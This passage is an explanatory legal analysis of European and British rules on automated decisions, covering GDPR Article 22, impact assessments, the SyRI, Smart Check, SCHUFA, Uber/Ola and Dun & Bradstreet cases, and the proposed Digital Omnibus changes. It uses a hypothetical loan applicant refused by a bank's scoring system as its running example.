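The Committee wanted human decision-makers in certain fields, whatever the method, whereas the legislators behind both bans mostly outlawed particular methods. Such bans firmly protect people against the worst grounds for a decision, but they do little for someone whom a system has judged wrongly on acceptable grounds, such as Pires's irregular income.

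### Closing a courier's account

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker. The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees.

Suppose a delivery app's software detects signs that a courier is letting someone else use their account. The software may flag the account, but an employee must decide whether to lock the courier out, and the account must stay open until then. A courier can't work without an account. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes people losing their income overnight when an app deactivates their accounts. If couriers could only complain afterwards, they would go unpaid in the meantime.

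Article 10 does not specify how much thought the employee must give the case. A platform that has one person confirm hundreds of suspensions a day could argue that a human made each decision, though the practice would hardly serve the rule's purpose.

Most couriers cannot yet enforce the rule. A directive requires governments to pass national laws, and until they do, people generally cannot rely on it in court against a private company. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on research by the news site EUobserver, lists only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as having met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three states the day before, without Lithuania.

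Haász adds that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans by the deadline, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Eurofound (2026), the EU agency for living and working conditions, noted that Germany had not published a draft by late September. On deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Most of the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through platforms live in countries that are late in implementing the directive.

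### The data protection impact assessment

Credit scoring is one of the decisions that the law allows after an assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The bank, as controller, must carry out this assessment.

The bank first has to check whether its plan needs an assessment. Among other cases, the article always requires one when decisions with legal or similarly significant effects are based on a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people. Credit scoring fits that description. The bank would still need an assessment if a loan officer made the final decision based on the score, because the wording does not require the decision to be fully automated.

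The bank then describes what it wants to do with the data and why. It must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, for example whether it needs three years of Pires's account history when one would do, or whether a simpler check of income and debts would be enough. At this step, someone could conclude that the bank should not use the system. The bank must also assess the risks to customers, such as wrongful refusals or discrimination, and set out the measures it will take against them. It must ask its data protection officer for advice if it has one and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. The Platform Work Directive is stricter and obliges platforms to consult their workers when they assess automated systems.

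The assessment produces a document, which the bank need not publish. If it shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the bank to consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and can take six more in complex cases. It can also prohibit the processing.

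A data protection impact assessment can stop a project, but the bank largely controls whether the data protection authority sees it. A manager who writes that staff training will reduce the risk to an acceptable level never has to send the authority anything. The authority can still investigate on its own initiative, usually after the system has begun refusing people.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

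Article 27 of the AI Act requires the deployer to carry out a second assessment before first using the system. This assessment covers all fundamental rights rather than focusing on the use of data. The requirement has been postponed and will apply from December 2027.

The duty covers public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, for nearly all the high-risk uses on the Act's list. The law firm Freshfields explains that the main exception is critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity. The duty also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance, so it applies to Pires's bank. It usually doesn't cover a private company that screens job applicants with AI, even though hiring is also on the high-risk list.

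The European Commission's *Article 27*, the online text of the provision, asks for six things:

- how the deployer will use the system in its own procedures;
- for how long and how often;
- which categories of people and groups the use is likely to affect;
- which specific harms they risk, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- how human oversight will work;
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including who is in charge and how people can complain.

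For Pires the third item matters most. The assessment will probably miss her if the bank writes "loan applicants". Writing "applicants with seasonal income" means someone has to consider how the score affects that group. The bank could ask an association of freelancers about this, but it does not have to. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. In similar cases the bank may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. That saves work, but a provider that overlooked festival workers when it built the system may well have overlooked them in its assessment too.

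The bank then sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act, using a form that the Commission's AI Office is to supply. If the data protection assessment already covers some of the points, the new assessment only has to complement it. The bank must update the information if it thinks something has changed.

Under Article 27, the bank does not need the authority's approval or have to wait for a reply. The authority can act against a dangerous system under other provisions, and a completed form may give it a reason to look. But none of the six items requires the bank to address whether it needs the system at all. The GDPR's assessment at least includes a test of necessity. In the AI Act's version, the deployer describes how it will use a system it has apparently already chosen. The Committee criticised much the same assumption in 2021.

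### The SyRI judgment

In one Dutch case, nobody outside the government could check such a choice. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a legal instrument for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and other bodies could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to link their files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including tax, property, housing and civic integration records.

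A risk model gave points for certain indicators, and anyone whose total passed a threshold became a potential hit. Analysts at a government inspectorate then checked the hits for errors. If they considered someone worth investigating, the minister could issue a "risk report", which could stay in a register for two years without anyone having to tell the person.

Several civil society organisations and two individuals sued the state over the SyRI legislation, and a trade union confederation joined them. The Hague District Court (2020) held on 5 February that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

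The court agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify interfering with private life, and it did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves. But the legislation failed because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to strike a fair balance. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the judges, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. As a result, the court could not confirm the government's claim that the model was a simple decision tree, and people named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it.

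The court found that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life, but expressly left open whether SyRI made automated decisions in the GDPR's sense. It did not rule on the other GDPR provisions that the claimants had invoked. Nor did it rule that SyRI discriminated, although it noted that the authorities had used the system only in so-called problem districts and saw a risk of links based on poverty or an immigrant background. Because of the secrecy, it could not assess whether the safeguards were enough to neutralise that risk.

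The government pointed out that analysts checked the hits for mistakes. The court found this human review an insufficient safeguard because the way the analysts made the final selection was also secret, so nobody could examine it.

The government had carried out an impact assessment for the legislation as a whole, before the GDPR began to apply, but none for the five individual projects. The GDPR can exempt an organisation from a separate assessment if a law regulates the processing and legislators have already assessed it, but the court would not accept that defence without further explanation. Each participating body had judged only whether its own data were necessary, and nobody independent had looked at all the linked files together. A national steering group gave advice, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

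The judges declared the SyRI provisions not binding. They refused to order the government to publish the risk models or delete all the data, and they left in place the general rule that lets authorities exchange data to combat fraud. So the judgment stopped this system but did not rule that a machine may never select people for a fraud investigation. A more transparent law with independent checks might have survived.

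### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam was much more open about Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. In January 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents, code and data, and the city complied immediately. MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw joined the investigation, and the results came out in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the method and the figures.

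Normally, city staff screened new applications and passed doubtful ones to an investigator. Smart Check was to take over the screening. It calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, none of which was explicitly gender, ethnic background or another protected characteristic. An application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The model could not reject anyone, but its score determined who would be investigated, which can be distressing even for people who have done nothing wrong.

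The city's written goals were fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better results than its caseworkers achieved. It first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly selected people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

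The developers then reweighted the training data, which came from past investigations. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, which was the measure of bias the city had chosen. By another measure, however, the correction widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

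The City of Amsterdam said in its public algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It planned to decide after a pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents.

From June to August 2023 the model screened every incoming application, this time with real consequences. Its bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and they were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the project. According to the account republished by the Pulitzer Center, officials had followed recommended practice and spent a great deal of time and money on it.

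The pilot probably led to too many investigations because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have corrected this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The figures also have limits. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Since the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, nobody could compare the two over the same months.

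The corrected model had looked acceptable on old applications, so an assessor writing before the pilot could in good faith have recommended going ahead. Smart Check was stopped because the city had decided to try it for three months, measure the results against its own aims and then decide again whether to use it. During the pilot, some applicants faced investigations they should never have faced. A bank could learn some of the same things with less harm to applicants by running a new scoring system alongside its loan officers for a few months without acting on the scores.

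Dropping the model did not make the screening fair, either. Amsterdam's caseworkers, too, had wrongly investigated women more often than men.

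## The European rule against decisions made by machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR is the EU's general limit on decisions that a machine makes by itself. It gives people a right "not to be subject to" certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", and it applies to banks, employers and welfare offices alike. A lawyer who wants to know whether an organisation has broken the rule works through four questions:

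1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Is the decision based solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have a legal effect on the person, or affect them about as seriously?
4. Does an exception apply, because of a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent?

If the first three answers are yes and the fourth is no, the decision is unlawful. The data protection authority can then fine the organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

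### Joana Pires's refusal, step by step

The bank's refusal to lend Pires €15,000 is plainly a decision. Before the refusal, the bank's system had calculated a 9% risk that she would fail to repay. The GDPR does not define "decision", and until 2023 it was unclear whether a calculation like that could be one too.

The refusal was also solely automated, since nobody at the bank looked at her application before the letter went out. To change that, a person would have had to take part in the decision about Pires herself before it took effect. The manager who bought the system and the person who set the limit at 6% made choices about loans in general. If that were enough, no decision would ever be solely automated, because someone always switches the machine on. A branch employee typing in her income would not be enough either. An officer who opens the file only after she complains is reviewing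 an automated decision, which was unlawful from the start if no exception applied.

The third question is whether the refusal affects her enough for the article to apply. It doesn't change her legal position, because she never had a right to the loan, whereas stopping a benefit she was entitled to would. But recital 71 of the GDPR lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the article covers, so the bank can hardly dispute this point.

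It is less certain whether the rule covers smaller matters. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities jointly finalised in 2018, the answer depends on how much the decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. The threshold may be fairly low in practice. One case that reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, began when a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. However, the Court's February 2025 ruling dealt with the explanation the customer could demand, not with the threshold.

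The bank would most likely rely on the first exception, which covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The guidelines rule this out only if the organisation could reach the same goal by an effective method that intrudes less on privacy. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job, according to the guidelines, may need software to draw up a shortlist. On a very strict reading, by contrast, automation is never necessary for a loan, because loan officers decided on credit long before anyone sold scoring systems.

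Pires's bank could instead send the applications its software would reject to loan officers. This would take more staff time, but most customers would still get a quick answer. In July 2023, in a case about Facebook's owner Meta, the Court of Justice interpreted a similar phrase elsewhere in the GDPR strictly. It held that processing is necessary for performing a contract only if it is objectively indispensable and no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. If the same standard applies to Article 22, the bank would probably fail it.

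A law can also authorise automated decisions if it contains suitable safeguards, and the recital mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. A legal duty to check whether customers can repay would not be enough to authorise an automated decision, because a bank can check this without leaving the decision to software.

The last exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given. If Pires has to tick a box saying "I agree to an automated decision" before she can apply, she has not had much of a choice. Her consent would more likely be valid if the bank let her choose between an immediate answer from the system and an answer from an officer a few days later.

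When the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must still give her certain safeguards, including the chance to have a person step in. Whichever exception it uses, the bank may not base the decision on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin, unless she explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. That rule is hard to follow with a system that learns from account histories, because regular payments to a clinic or a church can reveal a customer's health or religion, and the system may use them without anyone at the bank having chosen to.

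### A ban or a right to object

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 bans these decisions or lets people object to them. If it is a ban, Pires's bank needs a valid exception before its system refuses anyone. If it is a right to object, the bank can refuse customers automatically until one of them objects, and customers who do not know that a machine made the decision will not object.

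The wording favours a right to object, since the article uses the word "right" and is in the chapter on the rights of data subjects. The legislators could evidently have written a ban if they had wanted one, because on the same day as the GDPR they adopted a directive on data protection in policing that expressly requires member states to prohibit such decisions unless a law authorises them.

The exceptions suggest instead that the article applies even if nobody objects. If people had to object, an exception for those who have explicitly consented would be of little use, since hardly anyone consents to a decision and also objects to it. The 2018 guidelines therefore treated the article as a general prohibition. In December 2023 the Court of Justice agreed, describing it as a prohibition in principle that people do not have to invoke individually. This largely settled a dispute that dated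 back to the article's 1995 predecessor.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court made that statement in case C-634/21, about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA sells banks and shops scores that estimate how likely someone is to make their payments. A lender had turned down a person known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to provide the data it held and delete entries that were allegedly wrong.

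SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse, the German state where SCHUFA is based, saw no reason to act against SCHUFA. OQ took the commissioner to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score can itself be a decision under Article 22.

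The Court held that calculating the score is itself a solely automated decision if a third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and found that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and therefore automated. They found that the score significantly affects the person, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application in almost all cases if the score is too low.

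The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. Suppose Pires's bank had bought her score from a credit agency and had an officer sign the letter. The agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could say that a person had decided. Article 22 would then apply to neither of them, even though a machine had in effect made the decision. Pires could not demand meaningful information from the agency about the logic behind the score, because the GDPR grants that right in connection with automated decisions. The bank usually wouldn't have the information. The Court wanted to close this gap.

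The judgment changes less in the real version of Pires's case. Her bank runs the scoring system itself on its own customers' data, so the software firm never calculates anything about her, and the bank's letter counted as a solely automated decision even without the judgment. The judgment matters to her mainly because it makes it harder for the bank to avoid the rule by adding an employee's signature.

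### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court did not define the condition. German was the language of the case, and the German text is arguably stricter than the English one. In German, the condition is that the contract depends "maßgeblich", or roughly "decisively", on the score. In its public response, SCHUFA said that most of its clients found its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. Whether that takes them outside the judgment is debatable, because a bank can draw strongly on a score and still consider other things.

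Frequent agreement between officers and scores does not by itself show that the scores influence the officers. If officers refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with a bad score, they may be following the score, or the score may be good at identifying people they would have refused anyway. A bank could learn more by giving officers 200 old files with the scores hidden and giving comparable officers the same files with the scores visible. If the first group refuses 90 applicants and the second refuses 150, the scores are strongly influencing decisions. No court has to use this test, but it measures influence more directly than counting agreements does.

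The condition also makes an agency's duties depend on how its clients use its risk figures. One bank may reject everyone above a 6% risk, while another treats the figure as one of ten factors. The same calculation would then be an Article 22 decision for the first bank's customers but not for the second's, and the agency may not know how each bank uses the figure. The agency would also need its own exception. It has no contract with Pires, but it might be able to rely on the one she wants with the bank, because the GDPR refers to a contract with "a" data controller. The Wiesbaden court had to check whether a German provision on scoring could serve as an authorising law, and had already expressed serious doubts that the provision was compatible with EU law.

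Another open question was whether the reasoning covers an organisation that both calculates a score and uses it. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court dealt with this two weeks later, in a case about the public employment service. The service's software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, and advisers were supposed to make the final decision on support. Drawing on the SCHUFA judgment, the court sent the case back for the lower court to establish how far the advisers' decisions depended on the software's result. On this approach, Pires's bank could not avoid Article 22 merely because its own staff received the score. That seems right, since the effect on her is the same whether the bank or another company calculates it.

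### Symbolic reviewers at Uber and Ola

Some months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal questioned a company's claim that its staff made the decisions. Drivers from Britain and Portugal had sued the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola in the Netherlands, where each had a company responsible for the drivers' data. The court ruled on three cases on 4 April 2023.

One concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software had detected suspicious patterns, and the company said that specialists in its risk team in Kraków had examined the cases before it closed the accounts. The lower court had accepted this as human involvement in 2021, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, or how much real influence they had on the outcome, so it had not shown that their part was "much more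 than a purely symbolic act". The closures also clearly affected the drivers seriously enough for the rule to apply, because they ended the drivers' contracts and their income from the app.

The court therefore expected the company to prove that its reviewers mattered. This is sensible, because a driver can show that a message came from the app but cannot find out what somebody in Kraków looked at or for how long. Pires would be in the same position if she challenged a signed refusal.

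In the other two cases, the drivers mainly wanted information about how the apps managed them. The court found that Uber's automated systems for assigning rides and setting fares significantly affected drivers because their earnings depended on these systems. Ola used a fraud probability score and an earnings profile to distribute rides, and its system could also reduce a driver's pay for a journey. The court regarded these as automated decisions too. One badly assigned ride costs a driver very little, so the rulings suggest that a court may consider a system's effect over time, not only a single result.

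The Dutch rulings do not bind courts in other countries, but they are a useful guide to the Platform Work Directive's rule on closing workers' accounts, because a platform whose employee merely confirms suspensions would have trouble distinguishing that employee from Uber's reviewers in Kraków.

### When a signature is not enough

European lawyers most often assess human involvement using the criteria in the regulators' 2018 guidelines. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies the system's results without any actual influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant data. The organisation should record in its data protection impact assessment how far people are involved and at what stage.

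The guidelines do not set a minimum time, but nobody can consider all the relevant data in a few seconds. In practice, human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has information, competence, time and authority.

Suppose Pires's bank, worried about Article 22, has a loan officer sign each refusal. The officer handles 300 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves 90 seconds for each. The screen shows the applicant's name, the score and the limit. The officer can confirm the refusal with one click, but needs a written justification and a manager's approval to lend despite the score. The letter to Pires carries the officer's name and states that an employee has examined her application.

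This signature fails on every point. The officer lacks information because she doesn't see the five good summers in the applicant's account history. She also lacks competence, because nobody has warned her that the system tends to misjudge seasonal incomes. She has far too little time to read several years of transactions, and she has no authority to approve the loan alone.

The bank could fix some of this and still fall short. If it opened the full file to officers, trained them and let them lend on their own authority, but kept the target of 300 a day, hardly anyone would read the files. If it cut the number of cases but paid a bonus for agreeing with the system, officers would have time to disagree but would still have a financial reason not to. Spot checks would not be enough either, because if an officer properly examines one refusal in twenty, the other nineteen are still automated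 decisions.

A careful reading of the file may well lead the officer to the same refusal as the system. The decision is then no longer solely automated, so Article 22 would not apply and Pires would lose the safeguards attached to it. That is acceptable if someone really has considered her case, but it is a serious problem if the bank has only made it look that way, because she may never find out.

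### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. It would have replaced the right at the start of the article with a permission to make solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but only if the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

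The exceptions look the same as before, but the Commission added a phrase to the first. Automation could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Pires's bank could then no longer lose merely because a loan officer could have made the decision. An accompanying recital added that an organisation with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. The bank would therefore have to compare its automated options with each other, but apparently not with a decision by a person.

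The Commission left the rest of Article 22 unchanged, including the safeguards and the limits on sensitive data. Its wording would even have confirmed that the article is a ban with exceptions, because it said that such decisions may be automated "only where" an exception applied. But the wording would no longer have described this protection as a right belonging to the person.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has changed its position on the proposal more than once. Its first draft, of 20 February 2026, removed the proposed change entirely. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, welcomed the removal and recommended against reopening the matter.

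The second draft, in April, restored part of the change. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note to that draft, several governments had asked for a text that kept the prohibition with its limited exemptions and the article's character as a right. The draft did so, but it reintroduced a recital under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be taken without full automation. The draft mandate of 22 June, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the recital, stating that the fact that a human could make the decision does not prevent the organisation from automating it.

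Governments were supposed to approve the package at the end of June, but postponed it after Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from the industry association AAVIT. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, but mentions no change to automated decisions. The June recital therefore gives a good indication of the governments' position before the summer, but does not prove what they agreed in October.

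The European Parliament has not settled its position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and the two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. The current Article 22 applies until they finish.

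It matters whether the change is made in the article or only in a recital, because a recital cannot override the article. If the article still says only "necessary", the Court of Justice could continue to require that the decision be objectively indispensable, and a bank that had relied on the recital might be in breach.

### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened this rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. If Pires had applied to a bank in Leeds, the first three questions would be much the same, but the fourth would differ.

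Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The British statute thus includes the EU regulators' idea, but it does not list the information, time or authority a reviewer needs.

The bank in Leeds no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to automate its refusal. It needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the applicant's data, which can be its legitimate interest in lending efficiently. As safeguards under Article 22C, it must also give her information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older, stricter approach still applies under Article 22B to decisions that use sensitive data.

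Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful and which decisions count as similarly significant. Such regulations could give banks and applicants more certainty than the general wording does. They could also lower the standard without a new Act of Parliament, for example by counting a brief check as meaningful involvement in a whole class of cases.

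In a report of 14 September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights set out a demanding interpretation of the phrase. It wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" and that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer needs real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick advises a British government department on science but wrote in a personal capacity.

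Many organisations would find the committee's standard difficult to meet. A loan officer who sees "9%, refuse" before opening Pires's file may find it hard to form an independent view, even with an hour to spare. The bank could ask officers to read the file and note their own assessment before they see the score. But the report is a set of recommendations to the government, so it does not change what the bank in Leeds has to do today.

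### For and against a looser rule

Supporters of a looser rule can argue that the legislators wrote an exception for contracts, so they must have expected some organisations to be able to use it. If automation is never necessary when a human could have made the decision, the exception covers almost nothing, because people could decide on nearly all contracts themselves. The same organisation may also get different answers in different member states. The Council of the EU presented its recital as a clarification that makes the rule easier to apply, and the Commission has insisted that the package as a whole does not aim to weaken protection.

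Customers may gain too. Many people want an answer within a minute, and a bank that saves on loan officers might lend more cheaply or consider smaller loans, though nothing guarantees that it will pass the savings on. A strict rule can also backfire, because a bank that is unsure whether an exception covers it has a reason to have an employee hurriedly sign off on decisions and then declare that Article 22 no longer applies. Pires might well be better off with an openly automated refusal and the right to have a person review it than with a token reviewer and no such right.

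Opponents reply that the necessity test would become much weaker. EDRi warned that the Commission's version could make it easier to justify automated decisions wherever there is a contract. If a bank sells "loans in one minute", no human can keep that promise, so automation becomes necessary because of how the bank designed its product. The comparison with a loan officer currently forces the bank to justify that choice. Without it, almost any lender could meet the test by advertising speed. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* counts Article 22 among the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

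Safeguards after the decision also protect people less than a limit beforehand, since they can come too late for Pires and do nothing for customers who never complain. The British regime is the natural place to look for evidence of how much this matters, but it has been in force only since February 2026.

The argument about token reviewers is the best one for reform, but it does not support the reform the Commission proposed. Widening the contract exception would preserve the incentive to use token reviewers, because a bank would still escape the safeguards by claiming that a person had decided. Legislators could remove that incentive by applying the safeguards whenever a decision relies heavily on an automated result, even if a person signs it. The SCHUFA judgment goes some way towards this, and the Platform Work Directive goes further for couriers and drivers, who can demand an explanation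 even when an automated system only supported the decision.

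## Explanation, human review and the right to contest

Joana Pires hears from the bank only once the decision has taken effect. She has to know that it was automated before she can use her rights under the GDPR to ask why the bank refused her, have a person review her application, put her own case and contest the result. If that fails, she can go to the data protection authority or to court.

### Finding out that a machine decided

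Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the bank to tell customers about solely automated decisions with significant effects around the time it collects their data. The bank must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Most customers will find this, if at all, in a privacy notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, which draws on a 2022 review of cases, European courts and authorities expect the notice to describe the system in general. A customer who wants to know about her own refusal therefore has to ask the bank.

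A bank whose human reviewers play only a token role may not send even the general notice. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, warns that organisations can treat decisions reviewed this way as partly human and therefore tell people nothing about the automation. Those people then have no reason to ask questions, and the authority is unlikely to discover the breach. Levitina argues that organisations should always disclose automation and state how much of the decision a person makes.

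The AI Act also contains a duty to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. This duty applies even when the decision is not fully automated, but it starts only in December 2027.

### The right to reasons

Article 15(1)(h) lets Pires request information about the logic, significance and consequences of the automated decision. The bank normally has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. She can also ask for a copy of her data, to check whether the bank has recorded the wrong income or somebody else's debt.

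Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to have an individual decision explained. Only recital 71 mentions "an explanation of the decision reached", and a bank could take "the logic involved" to mean a general description of its system. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

A phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its assessment, but the agency objected that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

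In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, thought the agency had already said enough, and CK went to court again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to produce a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

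The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, in a way that let her understand which of her data it had used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The agency also could not use the system's complexity as a reason to refuse. The judges based this on the purpose of the explanation, since people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can usefully give their view or contest it.

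For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. *Ensuring Justice and Non-Discrimination in Automated Decision-Making* (Popescu Ljungholm, 2026) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed it partly because a company can give such an explanation without revealing its algorithm.

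### Trade secrets

The Court ruled that a company that wants to withhold information because it would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the Court ruled that a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

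This should rarely stop Pires from getting an answer, since the bank can tell her, without publishing the software firm's code, that her winter income counted against her. The bank is more likely not to know the reason. Levitina notes that organisations may lack the information they are supposed to pass on, and after the judgment the bank is responsible for solving that problem. A manager should therefore make sure, before buying a scoring system, that the software firm will supply reasons for individual results.

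### Two letters to Joana Pires

Suppose Pires asks for an explanation and the bank writes:

> Our automated system assessed your application based on your income, account history and other factors, using a recognised statistical method. Your result did not meet our lending criteria. The method is our supplier's trade secret, so we cannot give you further details.

This letter would not comply with the judgment. It refers to some of the data only as "other factors" and does not explain how any of the data affected the result, so Pires cannot tell what to contest. The bank also decided the trade secrets question by itself. Attaching the full formula would not help, because she could not work out from several hundred coefficients what went wrong.

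A better letter, with invented figures, might read:

> On 4 March our computer system refused your application for a loan of €15,000. No employee looked at it. The system used the amount you asked for and three years of payments into and out of your account. It estimated a 9% risk that you would fail to repay. We set it to refuse any application above 6%. Your estimate was high mainly because you had almost no income from December to February. The system relies on the records of earlier customers, most of them on a monthly salary, who often missed payments after a gap like this. You have always paid on time, which lowered your estimate, but not by enough. If you had earned the same amount each year in equal monthly payments, the estimate would have been 4% and the system would have approved the loan. You can ask a loan officer to look at your application again, send us anything you want the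 officer to consider, and contest the decision. You can also ask for a copy of your data.

This would probably be enough, provided it is true. The bank would have to run the system again with the payments spread evenly to know that the result is 4%. It should also not leave out another factor that mattered more. A refusal usually has several counterfactuals, so the bank can choose the least embarrassing one.

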